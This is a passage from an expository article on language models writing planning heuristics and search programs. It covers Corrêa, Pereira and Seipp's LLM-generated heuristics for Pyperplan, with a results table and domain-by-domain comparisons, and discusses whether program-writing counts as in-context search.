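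In the Game of 24, the tests caught code that removed the two chosen numbers by value, so it also deleted any duplicates. In Blocksworld, they caught code that let the arm pick up a second block while it was already holding one, which made the first block disappear.

Errors in code don't compound the way they do in a written trace. A correct function stays correct for a million states, and fixing a faulty one corrects every later search. But a bug can affect every problem the code is used on, and Cao and colleagues point out that passing the tests doesn't prove a program sound or complete.

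A formal proof can show that a planning method solves every task in its domain. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), models wrote general planning methods in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and produced such proofs for 12 of 13 benchmark domains. These methods replace search with a set procedure, so the approach suits domains where such a procedure exists.

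### Writing a heuristic for a planner

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics for larger problems. The prompt described the domain, showed two example tasks and gave sample heuristics for other domains. Each model wrote 25 heuristics per domain in Python, and an automatic process kept the one that solved the most training tasks. A planner then used this heuristic on much larger tasks without calling the model again.

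The planner was Pyperplan, a slow teaching program written in Python. The table compares it with Fast Downward, written in the much faster C++, on 720 tasks from eight domains.

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF, a standard heuristic | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Pyperplan | 305 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |
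| Best of six traditional heuristics | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Learned from training tasks in each domain | Fast Downward | 371 |

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics did as well as the best learned ones, even though they ran in a slower planner. All the paid model calls together cost about $7. DeepSeek-R1 cost about 77 cents per domain, less than the cost of running o1-preview on two small Blocksworld problems.

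The largest gains over the traditional heuristics were in Blocksworld and Spanner. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. In Spanner, it assigns each loose nut its own spanner and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough spanners. This corrects the mistake of treating one spanner as enough for all the nuts. Pyperplan solved 70 of the 90 Spanner tasks with DeepSeek-R1's heuristic and 30 with each of the traditional heuristics.

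Both domains have simple strategies. The gains didn't extend to every domain. In Sokoban, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 30 tasks, compared with 43 for the best traditional heuristic. In Floortile, it solved 4, compared with 14. The model's knowledge seems to help most in domains with regularities that a short function can capture.

Even among programs, expanding fewer states didn't always mean solving more tasks. In the Rovers domain, Pyperplan expanded more states with DeepSeek-R1's heuristic than with FF, but it solved more tasks because DeepSeek-R1's heuristic took less time to compute.

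A poor heuristic can slow this search, but it can't make the planner return an invalid plan, because the planner applies the rules itself. Two other papers used similar methods. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) had models write heuristics in Rust for problems with numerical quantities, and often matched the best planners for such problems. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) also had models write policies, which are programs that choose the next action directly. It found that soundness mattered for performance but completeness wasn't always necessary.

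The newest models can also write valid plans directly, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the later tests by Corrêa and colleagues. But planning this way takes another long model run for every task, while a heuristic works for the whole domain.

### Does writing a search program count as searching?

When a model writes a search program and runs it, the program generates the alternatives, stores the frontier and backtracks from dead ends. These states may never appear in the model's context. This is therefore not in-context search, and it doesn't show that the model could keep track of a search in its own text. It isn't quite external search either, because the program never calls the model to propose or judge steps.

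The model and the program together do search, which may be enough for someone who only needs a solution. A model that recognizes a search problem, codes its rules correctly and chooses a suitable algorithm has shown that it understands the problem.

Writing a program also isn't always possible. The crossword program needed a list of candidate words, and many everyday problems have no exact rules for what can follow from a state. For those problems, a language model may be the only practical way to generate or judge the next steps.

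A model may also search for the program itself. In their selection process, Corrêa and colleagues compared 25 heuristics but never went back to improve an earlier one. A model that writes a program and, when it fails a test, returns to an earlier version to try another change is searching explicitly in its own text. This search is over programs, and it usually needs to try far fewer programs than the number of states each program can examine.
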